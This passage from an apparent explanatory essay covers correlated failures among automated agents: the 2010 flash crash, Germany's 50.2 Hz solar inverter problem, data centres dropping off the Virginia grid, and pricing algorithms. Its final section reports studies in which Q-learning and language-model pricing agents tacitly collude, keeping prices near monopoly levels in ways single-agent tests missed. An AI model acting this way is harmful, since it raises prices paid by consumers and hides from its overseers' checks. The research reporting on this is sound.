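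Individual shares fared worse, partly because of *arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between linked markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling to the stock exchanges, where many buyers had already stopped trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to a description quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The futures price was already recovering when Accenture reached one cent.

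### Feedback through volume

Selling a fixed share of trading volume makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also counts resales. If the fund sells a contract to one trader, who sells it to another, who sells it to a third, the volume is three contracts. The program then sells 9 per cent of three contracts, although the fund has sold only one.

Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. The program's sales settle at

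900 ÷ (1 − 0.09m) contracts a minute.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 3 | 1,233 |
| 6 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 4,737 |
| 12 | keep growing, by at least 8 per cent a minute |

When m exceeds 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one further contract in the next minute. The Millennium Bridge had the same kind of threshold.

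The real program did sell fast, at about 2,700 contracts a minute until the pause. On the three previous days, E-mini volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, 9 per cent would be about 530 contracts a minute, a fifth of the program's actual rate, and the whole order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. The joint report noted that the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using several programs and some manual trading.

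Kyle (2014) concluded in the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the hot-potato trading had sped up the program. That is plausible, but trading was already heavy before the order began, and frightened investors would have added to the volume anyway. Nobody has shown that the loop passed its threshold. It could have mattered even below the threshold, since in the example the program sells twice as fast when each contract changes hands six times instead of once.

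### Withdrawal at a common trigger

Feedback through volume explains why the selling sped up but not why the buyers disappeared. Because most intermediaries limit how much they can hold or lose, a falling price acts as a *common trigger*, an event that many agents with the same rule respond to at once. Traders who have never dealt with each other can leave the market at the same time because they all watch the same price, much as devices on a power grid can switch off together.

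In a hypothetical market, 100 traders each offer to buy 10 contracts at every price. A sale of 1,000 contracts uses up one price level. With 50 traders left, the same sale uses up two levels, and with 10 left, ten. Each larger fall pushes more of the remaining traders past their limits. The waiting buyers damp the market's swings, much as seated spectators steady a grandstand until they start jumping too.

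In the futures market, though, the intermediaries' limited capacity to hold contracts seems to have mattered more than their withdrawal. Their share of trading fell only from about 45 per cent to 38 per cent, on a day when total volume more than doubled. The slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. The fast traders did sell about 2,000 contracts shortly before it, as the price dropped further. But during the fall, long-term investors as a group sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than they bought, more than five times the most the intermediaries held together at any time. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders bought most of that excess.

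Withdrawal was clearer in the stock market. The joint report described trading firms whose systems paused automatically after large price moves so that staff could check for faulty data. Some of the data was faulty. Aldrich and colleagues found that the delay in reporting trades in the largest S&P 500 fund grew to 90 seconds during the crash. They could not tell whether the delay drove traders away or only resulted from the rush of trading.

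The rules that combined on 6 May would each have been reasonable for one trader.

| Rule | Why one trader would use it | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a fixed share of volume | Avoids swamping a quiet market | Selling sped up as others resold the contracts |
| Hold little and resell quickly | Limits losses from a sudden price change | Added volume without absorbing much selling |
| Stop trading after a large price move | Protects against losses and bad data | Removed buyers when sellers most needed them |
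| Buy the cheaper of two linked assets and sell the dearer | Earns a profit and keeps prices aligned | Carried the selling from futures into shares |
| Sell if the price falls to a set level | Caps an investor's loss | Added sell orders as prices fell |

The two mechanisms need different remedies. A price limit on the fund's program would have stopped the volume loop, but it would not have stopped traders from leaving together after some other shock. Giving traders different limits would spread out their departures, but it would not slow a program tied to volume.

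### The dispute over blame

In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton summarized the joint report as finding "no one culprit". People have still proposed several possible culprits.

The fund's order is the obvious candidate. Its 75,000 contracts were over twelve times the 6,000 that intermediaries were willing to hold. The order was less than 2 per cent of that day's volume, but that comparison is less useful because most of the volume came from traders buying and selling within the day. How forcefully the program sold is less clear. The market data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, while an analysis of the fund's own records found that it did this with about half of its orders and sold at once with the other half.

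Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. This only partly clears them, because agents can contribute to a hazard while behaving much as usual, as the walkers on the Millennium Bridge did. On ordinary days, the fast traders tended to take the last orders at a price just before it moved. They did 34 per cent of all buying that took waiting sell orders, but 58 per cent of such buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. They traded similarly on 6 May. This habit matters little when the order book is full, but it may have sped up the fall as the book emptied.

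Others blame the structure of the market. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers suggestive evidence that the arbitrage linking separate markets broke down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in a single market. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower traders who invest for other reasons. If that is right, the danger depends on the mix of traders, and no single trader's records would reveal it. Aldrich and colleagues present the model as only one possible explanation.

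In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded on his own in London. He had been *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois finds that his program kept fake sell orders for up to 3,600 contracts in the order book for more than two hours on 6 May 2010. They made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., when they nearly equalled all the buy orders, but he placed other fake orders until 2:45.

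James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the whole order book but did not look for spoofing. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and agreed to more than $38 million in penalties (CFTC, 2016). After he helped prosecutors catch others, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

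Sarao's guilt doesn't prove that he caused the crash. The court found only that he "contributed to" the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and its order came from a settlement that barred him from disputing the findings. Figures in the order suggest that his usual effect was small. While his main program was running, the price fell by an average of just over one tick, the smallest possible price change, whereas it fell by roughly 200 ticks in the crash. On 5 May he placed even more fake orders than usual for over an hour, and no crash followed. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no link between later price moves and orders as far from the current price as his were. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but could not rule out that some programs reacted to his orders.

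The evidence best supports the explanation that a large order, executed without regard to price, set off the crash when traders were already nervous. Its effect grew as it passed through many traders who could each absorb only a little and had similar limits. Sarao may have made the market somewhat more fragile. Nobody knows how much each factor contributed, because nobody can rerun the day or inspect all the programs involved.

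"Individually benign" therefore describes only the market makers, the arbitrageurs, the investors with stop-loss orders and probably the fast traders. It fits the fund less well, because the fund ran its program in a stressed market with no price limit, though the program would probably have done little harm in a calm one. It does not fit Sarao, who meant to deceive. The crash resembles the collapse at Angers, where a storm and rusty cables contributed along with the soldiers' movements.

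### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose by about as much. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a flash rally. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no single order or piece of news explains the sudden move. Fast trading firms stayed active and did more than half of the trading, while banks that normally deal in these bonds offered less or asked for wider margins. Unlike in 2010, there was no single large seller, trading didn't pause, and prices never became absurd. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". If so, removing large careless sellers and spoofers won't eliminate such events.

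### Circuit breakers and price bands

The pause on 6 May came from a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops trading before or after an extreme price move. The CME's version checked whether a chain of automatic stop orders was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. If so, it blocked all trades for five seconds but let people add, change and cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. The pause interrupted both mechanisms, because the volume loop can't run without trades and the delay gave buyers time to return.

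The price turned almost immediately after the pause, which is the best-known evidence for circuit breakers. But this is only one case, and Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible cause. At about the same time, the delay in the data on the S&P 500 fund reached 90 seconds, and the system began to label late reports as delayed, so traders could tell which prices were out of date. The pause may also have helped the data catch up, in which case both explanations are partly right.

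The stock market did not fall far enough that day to trigger the rule that halts all trading. In response, US exchanges introduced temporary pauses for individual shares. A committee advising the CFTC and SEC then made 14 recommendations, including an extension of the temporary measures, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Under the permanent price bands that followed, shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented a share trading at $40 from selling for one cent three minutes later.

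Price bands reliably block trades at absurd prices, but trading pauses can lead more firms to withdraw from the market. On 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading before recovering much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements found that a pause in sterling futures trading at the CME seems to have made the crash worse. Some firms in the much larger currency market used the futures price as a guide and withdrew when it was no longer available.

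A known limit can also prompt many traders to act at once. In January 2016, China began to pause share trading after a 5 per cent fall and to close the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did, although prices might have fallen steeply without the rule. The CME's pause gave traders less reason to rush because it lasted only five seconds.

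### AI traders built on similar models

The trading programs involved in the 2010 flash crash came from different firms and followed different rules, though many had similar limits. AI could make traders more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discusses this risk in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). According to PYMNTS's summary, *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, firms that use similar models and data are more likely to hold similar positions, which could enlarge a sell-off when they all respond to the same shock. The Bank also sees a possible benefit from AI, because better risk management and more personalised strategies could make firms less alike.

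In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI. In October 2025, it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked comparable data. Regulators therefore don't know how many traders depend on the same model, so they can't estimate a critical number.

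In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee about the Bank's next steps. Claw Times reported that the Bank would run stress tests for herding by AI agents, but the passage it quotes describes a more general scenario analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, markets and financial stability.

Experimental evidence is limited but somewhat reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic herding experiment with language models as the traders. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own clues than human participants had, so they herded less. The researchers could still induce herding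 by explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit.

This experiment tests whether AI traders copy each other, but the Bank of England's concern does not depend on copying. A thousand instances of one model could read the same headline and decide to sell, each without knowing what the others were doing. In the experiment, the private clues gave the models different reasons to act. A closer test of that concern would give many traders the same news and compare a market where they all use one model with one where they use several.

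## Identical settings on a power grid

During the 2010 flash crash, many traders reached similar limits at once as the price fell, and some stopped buying. Devices on a power grid can also disconnect at the same time. Technical rules often set the limits at which they disconnect, so engineers can calculate the danger in advance.

### Frequency and voltage

Mains electricity reverses direction many times a second. Its *frequency* is the number of full cycles per second, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators across a connected grid turn in step. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains that the frequency is therefore the same from Portugal to Turkey, apart from differences lasting a few seconds. When power stations supply more than customers use, the generators speed up and the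 frequency rises. When there is a shortage, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A simple sensor in a wall socket can therefore measure the balance of supply and demand across a continent.

*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire, and it varies from place to place. A short circuit, which is one kind of fault, lowers the voltage nearby until automatic switches disconnect the faulty line, often in less than a tenth of a second. Voltage rises when many customers suddenly stop drawing power, because the lines then carry less power. A voltage dip is more local than a change in frequency, but it can still reach every large building in a district at once.

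### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

From 2005–06, German rules required generators on low-voltage networks, including rooftop solar systems, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. In a solar system, the inverter, which converts the panels' output into mains current, measured the frequency and switched the system off. The rule was a safety measure, because an abnormal frequency can mean that a neighbourhood has lost its connection to the main grid, and solar systems that kept supplying power there could endanger people who thought the wires were dead.

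Solar power was negligible when the rule began. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of it, roughly 70 per cent on low-voltage networks, according to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. The German economics ministry's web page *Grid-related ancillary services* says that about 9 GW could have switched off at once on a sunny day. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW. The European grid kept enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of 3 GW, so either loss would have been at least three times what the reserve was meant to cover.

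A surplus of power would push the frequency up to 50.2 Hz, and the solar systems would disconnect, leaving too little power and making the frequency plunge. At 49.5 Hz it would reach another common shutoff setting, used by 27 GW of wind, biomass, small hydroelectric and other plants, by the ministry's count. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the grid. ENTSO-E's simulations showed that, until retrofits were complete, the first round of cuts would not have prevented a collapse at times of high output from small generators.

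Such a collapse never happened. Frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, but there was much less solar power to lose then. The evidence for a collapse therefore comes from simulation, though the shared setting and the amount of solar capacity that used it were documented.

### The critical number of solar systems

Let N be the number of systems that share a setting, p the average output of each at that moment, and L the largest sudden loss the grid can survive. The threshold lies at

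Np = L.

*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a summary from FNN, the German technical forum for power networks, counted about 315,000 low-voltage systems that needed changes. Their combined capacity was 9 GW, an average of 29 kW each. At full power, about 105,000 of them would reach the 3 GW limit. At a quarter of full power, it would take 420,000, and at night the hazard would disappear.

ENTSO-E calculated the limit more carefully by simulating the whole continental grid. It concluded that no more than 4.5 GW of output should disconnect at 50.2 Hz, which corresponds to about 6 GW of installed capacity, or 210,000 systems of average German size. This limit is probably higher than 3 GW because a grid at 50.2 Hz already has too much power, so the first part of the loss only removes the surplus.

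This threshold does not depend on feedback, because each inverter would switch off at 50.2 Hz even if it were the only one. On the Millennium Bridge, each extra walker reduced the damping, and an engineer could have measured this reduction before the deck began to sway. Adding inverters with the 50.2 Hz setting would have produced no similar warning sign while the frequency stayed below 50.2 Hz. However, anyone with a list of the installed systems and their settings could have found the problem with simple arithmetic.

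Tests of individual inverters could not have found this hazard. The rule required each inverter to switch off at 50.2 Hz, so certification helped give hundreds of thousands of devices the same dangerous setting. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by DNV, a company that tests and certifies equipment, recommends testing the system as well as its components. Copies of one AI model could likewise share a response.

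### Staggered and graded settings

Suppose 9 GW of solar power is running, the grid has 2 GW too much power, and the frequency is rising past 50.2 Hz. The table compares three rules for the same solar systems, ignoring any help from other power stations.

| Rule | Frequency at which the rise stops | Solar power lost | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switch off at 50.2 Hz | 50.20 Hz | 9 GW | 7 GW short |
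| Equal groups switch off at 16 settings from 50.25 to 51.00 Hz | 50.40 Hz | 2.25 GW | 0.25 GW short |
| Each system cuts its output by 4 per cent for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz | about 50.76 Hz | 2 GW | balanced |

With staggered settings, four groups disconnect and the other twelve never reach their limits, while with a graded response none disconnect. The number of systems and their total capacity are the same in every row.

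Germany's retrofit law, the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2012), used both remedies. It required a graded response from existing inverters that could provide one. Other inverters on low-voltage networks received one of 16 cut-off settings, spread evenly over the affected capacity in each grid operator's zone. Owners could leave an inverter unchanged if even this adjustment would have meant replacing it. Inverters with staggered settings also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

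The law mainly covered low-voltage systems above 10 kilowatts, with the largest due by August 2013 and the smallest by the end of 2014. FNN expected most of them to need a visit from an electrician, and put the cost at 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 550 euros per system. Network charges covered half the cost, and under a Bundestag bill the other half was to come from the renewable energy levy on electricity bills. The work ran late, and by August 2014 installers had retrofitted about 200,000 systems, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), which attributed the delays to the number of companies involved.

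Even after the German and Italian retrofits, ENTSO-E expected about 8.2 GW of capacity across continental Europe to remain set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, so it urged other countries to act. Its 6 GW limit applies only to the combined capacity of devices that share a setting. Inverters that reduce their output gradually have been mandatory across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire reports that they have already helped to steady the frequency.

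Measurement errors may have given the inverters some accidental variety. *Resilience of the DSO network near to 50.2Hz* (Vangulick, Ernst and Van Cutsem, 2017) simulated about 8 GW of solar power with the old setting after a sudden loss of 3 GW of demand. If every inverter measured the frequency perfectly, the grid needed 2,150 megawatts (MW) of reserve to recover. If their measurements varied with a standard deviation of 0.033 Hz, it needed only 300 MW, because the inverters switched off at slightly different times. But the researchers based that variation on the largest error a technical standard allowed, not on measurements of real inverters. Inverters of the same make might also share the same error, which would bring back some of the danger.

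Staggering works at high frequency because each solar system that disconnects reduces the surplus. But at low frequency, each disconnection worsens the shortage and pushes the frequency towards the next group's setting, so staggered limits could trigger one after another. ENTSO-E therefore treated all the settings between 49 and 50 Hz as parts of one cascade, and allowed systems with those settings a combined output of only 2.35 GW. The German law staggers only the upper limits, and sets the lower limit for retrofitted solar systems at 47.5 Hz, far below normal operation.

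### Data centres in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes what followed. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, and the attempts left the area with six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

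The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres that had switched to their own backup power. Of this, 1,260 MW was lost at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Many data centres had a rule based on the number of dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switched the site to backup power, and it stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand.

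The reconnection attempts and the counting rule were each reasonable precautions, and NERC attributes most of the loss to their interaction. Varying the limit on dips would have reduced the loss. If the 1,260 MW had been split evenly between limits of three, four, five and six dips a minute, 315 MW would have left the grid at the third dip and 315 MW at the fourth. The rest would have stayed, because no minute contained more than four dips. The line's owner could also have waited more than a minute between rounds of attempts, so that no minute contained more than two dips.

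The grid coped easily in 2024. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back down. But NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so many customers. Another 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia on 17 February 2025. NERC (2026) separately reviewed cryptocurrency mines in Texas, which also reduced their demand during voltage dips.

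The largest event so far happened on 22 July 2026, after a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, from the regional grid operator, reports that 2,970 MW of data centre load left the grid first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave. The net loss was about 3,800 MW. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

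If the grid operator's account is right, feedback added to the effect of the common trigger this time, and each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 more. That is well below the one-for-one ratio at which such a chain would sustain itself. However, in the timeline from Dominion, the local utility, the second wave came only ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, so repeated dips may have contributed. The findings are preliminary. If high voltage was the cause, staggered high-voltage limits would be a poor remedy, because each data centre that disconnects raises the voltage for the others.

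### Rules for staying connected

Until recently, NERC's mandatory standards did not cover data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit the first standards for them by the end of the year. These standards passed their final ballot in October, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW on lines of 100 kilovolts or more. But NERC left minimum requirements for staying connected during a disturbance to a later phase, which it expects to reach in 2027.

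Regional operators have moved faster on this point. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would require sites to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when the voltage falls below half its normal level. In milder dips, they would have to stay connected for longer but could reduce their power in proportion to the voltage. They would have to return to at least 90 per cent of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft would also bar sites from switching to backup power solely because a set number of dips had occurred. A site whose equipment needs such a limit would have to be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

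A site that met these limits would have stayed connected in July 2024, apart perhaps from its cooling equipment, which may switch off in very deep dips. PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November 2026, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) says existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM serves about 10 GW of these large computing sites and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. Texas regulators have approved a similar rule, but *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that the Texas rule exempts sites that were operating or had permission to connect by 14 November 2025. Germany also changed the rules only for new solar systems at first, and then had to retrofit the old ones.

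The American rules mostly move the shared disconnection point further from everyday conditions. They set a minimum tolerance for voltage dips, and if every owner chooses exactly that minimum, a deep dip lasting longer than a quarter of a second could still make all the sites disconnect at once. The German law avoided this by assigning different settings to different systems. Sites can also cause trouble by reconnecting at the same time, and NERC warned in its review of the July 2024 event that an uncontrolled return could be hard for operators to manage. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how quickly large computing sites can change their demand.

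## Pricing algorithms that raise margins only when rivals use them too

Some pricing software learns which prices earn the most from experience, including how rivals respond, whereas the data centres in Virginia switched off according to fixed settings. Researchers can study the result at petrol stations, because stations post their prices in public and many local markets contain only one, two or three of them.

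### German petrol stations

Pricing algorithms became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied their effect on margins, the difference between a station's fuel price and the wholesale price. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software.

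Since 2013, German stations have had to report each price change at once to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country. But they had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary article with the same title. The researchers used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, the researchers counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

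Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station might both buy new software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper through training or subsidies, but its decision to do so should not depend on the manager or local conditions at one station.

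By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, and by almost 40 per cent where all the stations in a two- or three-station market adopted. In an earlier version of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), average margins and prices in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted, but margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or roughly 38 per cent, when both did. Adopting stations with no competitor in their postcode area had no significant change in average margin, and their highest prices fell.

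Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. A trial at one station would have shown no increase, and neither would a six-month trial at both.

If margins rise only when every station in a market adopts a pricing algorithm, the number of affected markets grows faster than adoption. If stations adopt independently of each other, then at 20 per cent adoption both stations have adopted in 4 per cent of two-station markets. At 40 per cent adoption the figure is 16 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 64 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because real adoption partly follows brands.

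### How two learning programs keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account of the mechanism. It simulates two simple programs selling competing products in the same market. In each period, both programs set their prices simultaneously, and each then receives its own profit and the other's price.

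The programs used *Q-learning*. Each keeps a table with a score for every price it could set in every situation, where a situation is a set of recent prices. It usually sets the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random. It then updates the score of the price it used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

Here α sets how far the score moves each time, and δ, which is less than 1, sets how much future profit counts. Because of the last term, a price that earns a lot now can still get a low score if it leads to a situation with poor profits.

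In a market like this, the competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The programs typically settled on prices well above that level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They had no instruction to cooperate, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Economists call the low prices a punishment, although each program was only choosing prices according to its scores.

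The table follows a hypothetical price cut in the same demand model. Each unit costs €1 to supply, and there are 100 potential customers. The competitive price is €1.47 and the monopoly price is €1.92.

| Period | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | €1.80 | €1.80 | €32.7 | €32.7 |
| 1 | €1.60 | €1.80 | €36.3 | €21.8 |
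| 2 | €1.60 | €1.60 | €27.2 | €27.2 |
| 3 | €1.70 | €1.70 | €30.4 | €30.4 |
| 4 | €1.75 | €1.75 | €31.7 | €31.7 |
| 5 | €1.80 | €1.80 | €32.7 | €32.7 |

The first seller gains about €4 from its price cut in period 1 but loses about €9 over the next three periods, so the cut is unprofitable. Matching the cut instead of ignoring it raises the second seller's profit from €21.8 to €27.2.

The outcome depends on how fast the second seller responds. If the response took three periods instead of one, the first seller would gain about €11 before it and lose about €9 after it, so the cut would be profitable. This may be why margins in Germany did not rise when only one station had adopted the software, since a station with fast software can still profit by undercutting a slow rival. Assad and colleagues found that when both stations had adopted, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an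 immediate cut of its own. They found no similar change in how stations responded to price rises.

### Language models as price setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or price wars.

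The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 with both versions, averaging about 1.69 with the second. They were higher still with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's.

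Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices by going back to early periods and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose, on average, by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, and the average price was 1.79, about 22 per cent above the competitive level.

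Tests of a single agent did not reveal this. With no competitor, GPT-4 found nearly the most profitable price in all three runs, as a good pricing tool should. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

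| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

As in Germany, prices rose most when the rival used the same kind of software. But after the third seller, each additional one lowered the price. The danger depends on the share of sellers who use the software. Adding competitors can reduce that danger, whereas a larger crowd made the Millennium Bridge less stable.

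Different models can also keep prices high together. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets using inexpensive models from four companies and measured the share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92 per cent, but a mix of one Claude, one Gemini, one DeepSeek and one GPT seller captured only 2 per cent.

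Buying software from different suppliers is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and neither is having more sellers. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13 per cent above the competitive price, close to Keppo and colleagues' figure for four sellers, but the four Claude sellers charged over 40 per cent above it. Lee used the cheapest models with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may not rank the same way.

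Prices also depend on how sellers use the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set one price each period based on the full record of both sellers' prices. When agents chose a range of prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own profits, competition between them pushed prices down towards the competitive level.

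### Doubts about the evidence

The German study's weakest point is that nobody observed the software directly. A manager who started watching competitors more closely might also change prices more often and respond faster, and so count as an adopter. Random errors like this would tend to hide a difference between markets rather than create one. The changes also clustered around the time the software became available, which supports the classification. A more serious problem is that the study uses response speed both to identify adopters and to help explain the rise in margins, so the finding that adopters match price cuts quickly is weaker evidence than it looks. This objection applies less to the effect on margins, because that appeared a year later.

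The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates differ between versions, but every version shows the contrast between partial and full adoption. A 2020 working paper by Assad put the rise in margins at 28 per cent where both stations adopted, while a 2024 webinar summary from MSI, a marketing research institute, gives 30 per cent for markets with two or three stations.

That contrast may not hold in other markets. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents a model in which one seller with faster pricing software can raise every seller's prices without collusion. Pricing software may also have benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports some evidence that landlords' algorithms lower rents faster in a downturn.

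The simulation results depend on the learning method. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard methods, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices. This market is harsher than the one Calvano and colleagues used, so the result does not contradict theirs, but it does mean that learning does not automatically produce high prices. Calvano and colleagues found that their result held when sellers' costs differed, when demand was uncertain, and when there were three or four sellers, though it weakened with more sellers.

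Training time is another difficulty. The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and a station that changed its price ten times a day would take well over a century to complete 500,000. But the programs' prices began to rise much earlier, and commercial software starts with historical data. Language models need no separate training for the market, and Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 periods.

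Even so, the year's delay in Germany does not prove that the software learned to punish price cuts. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. If both stations in a market had the same supplier, the design of its software or its use of their data might have raised margins instead.

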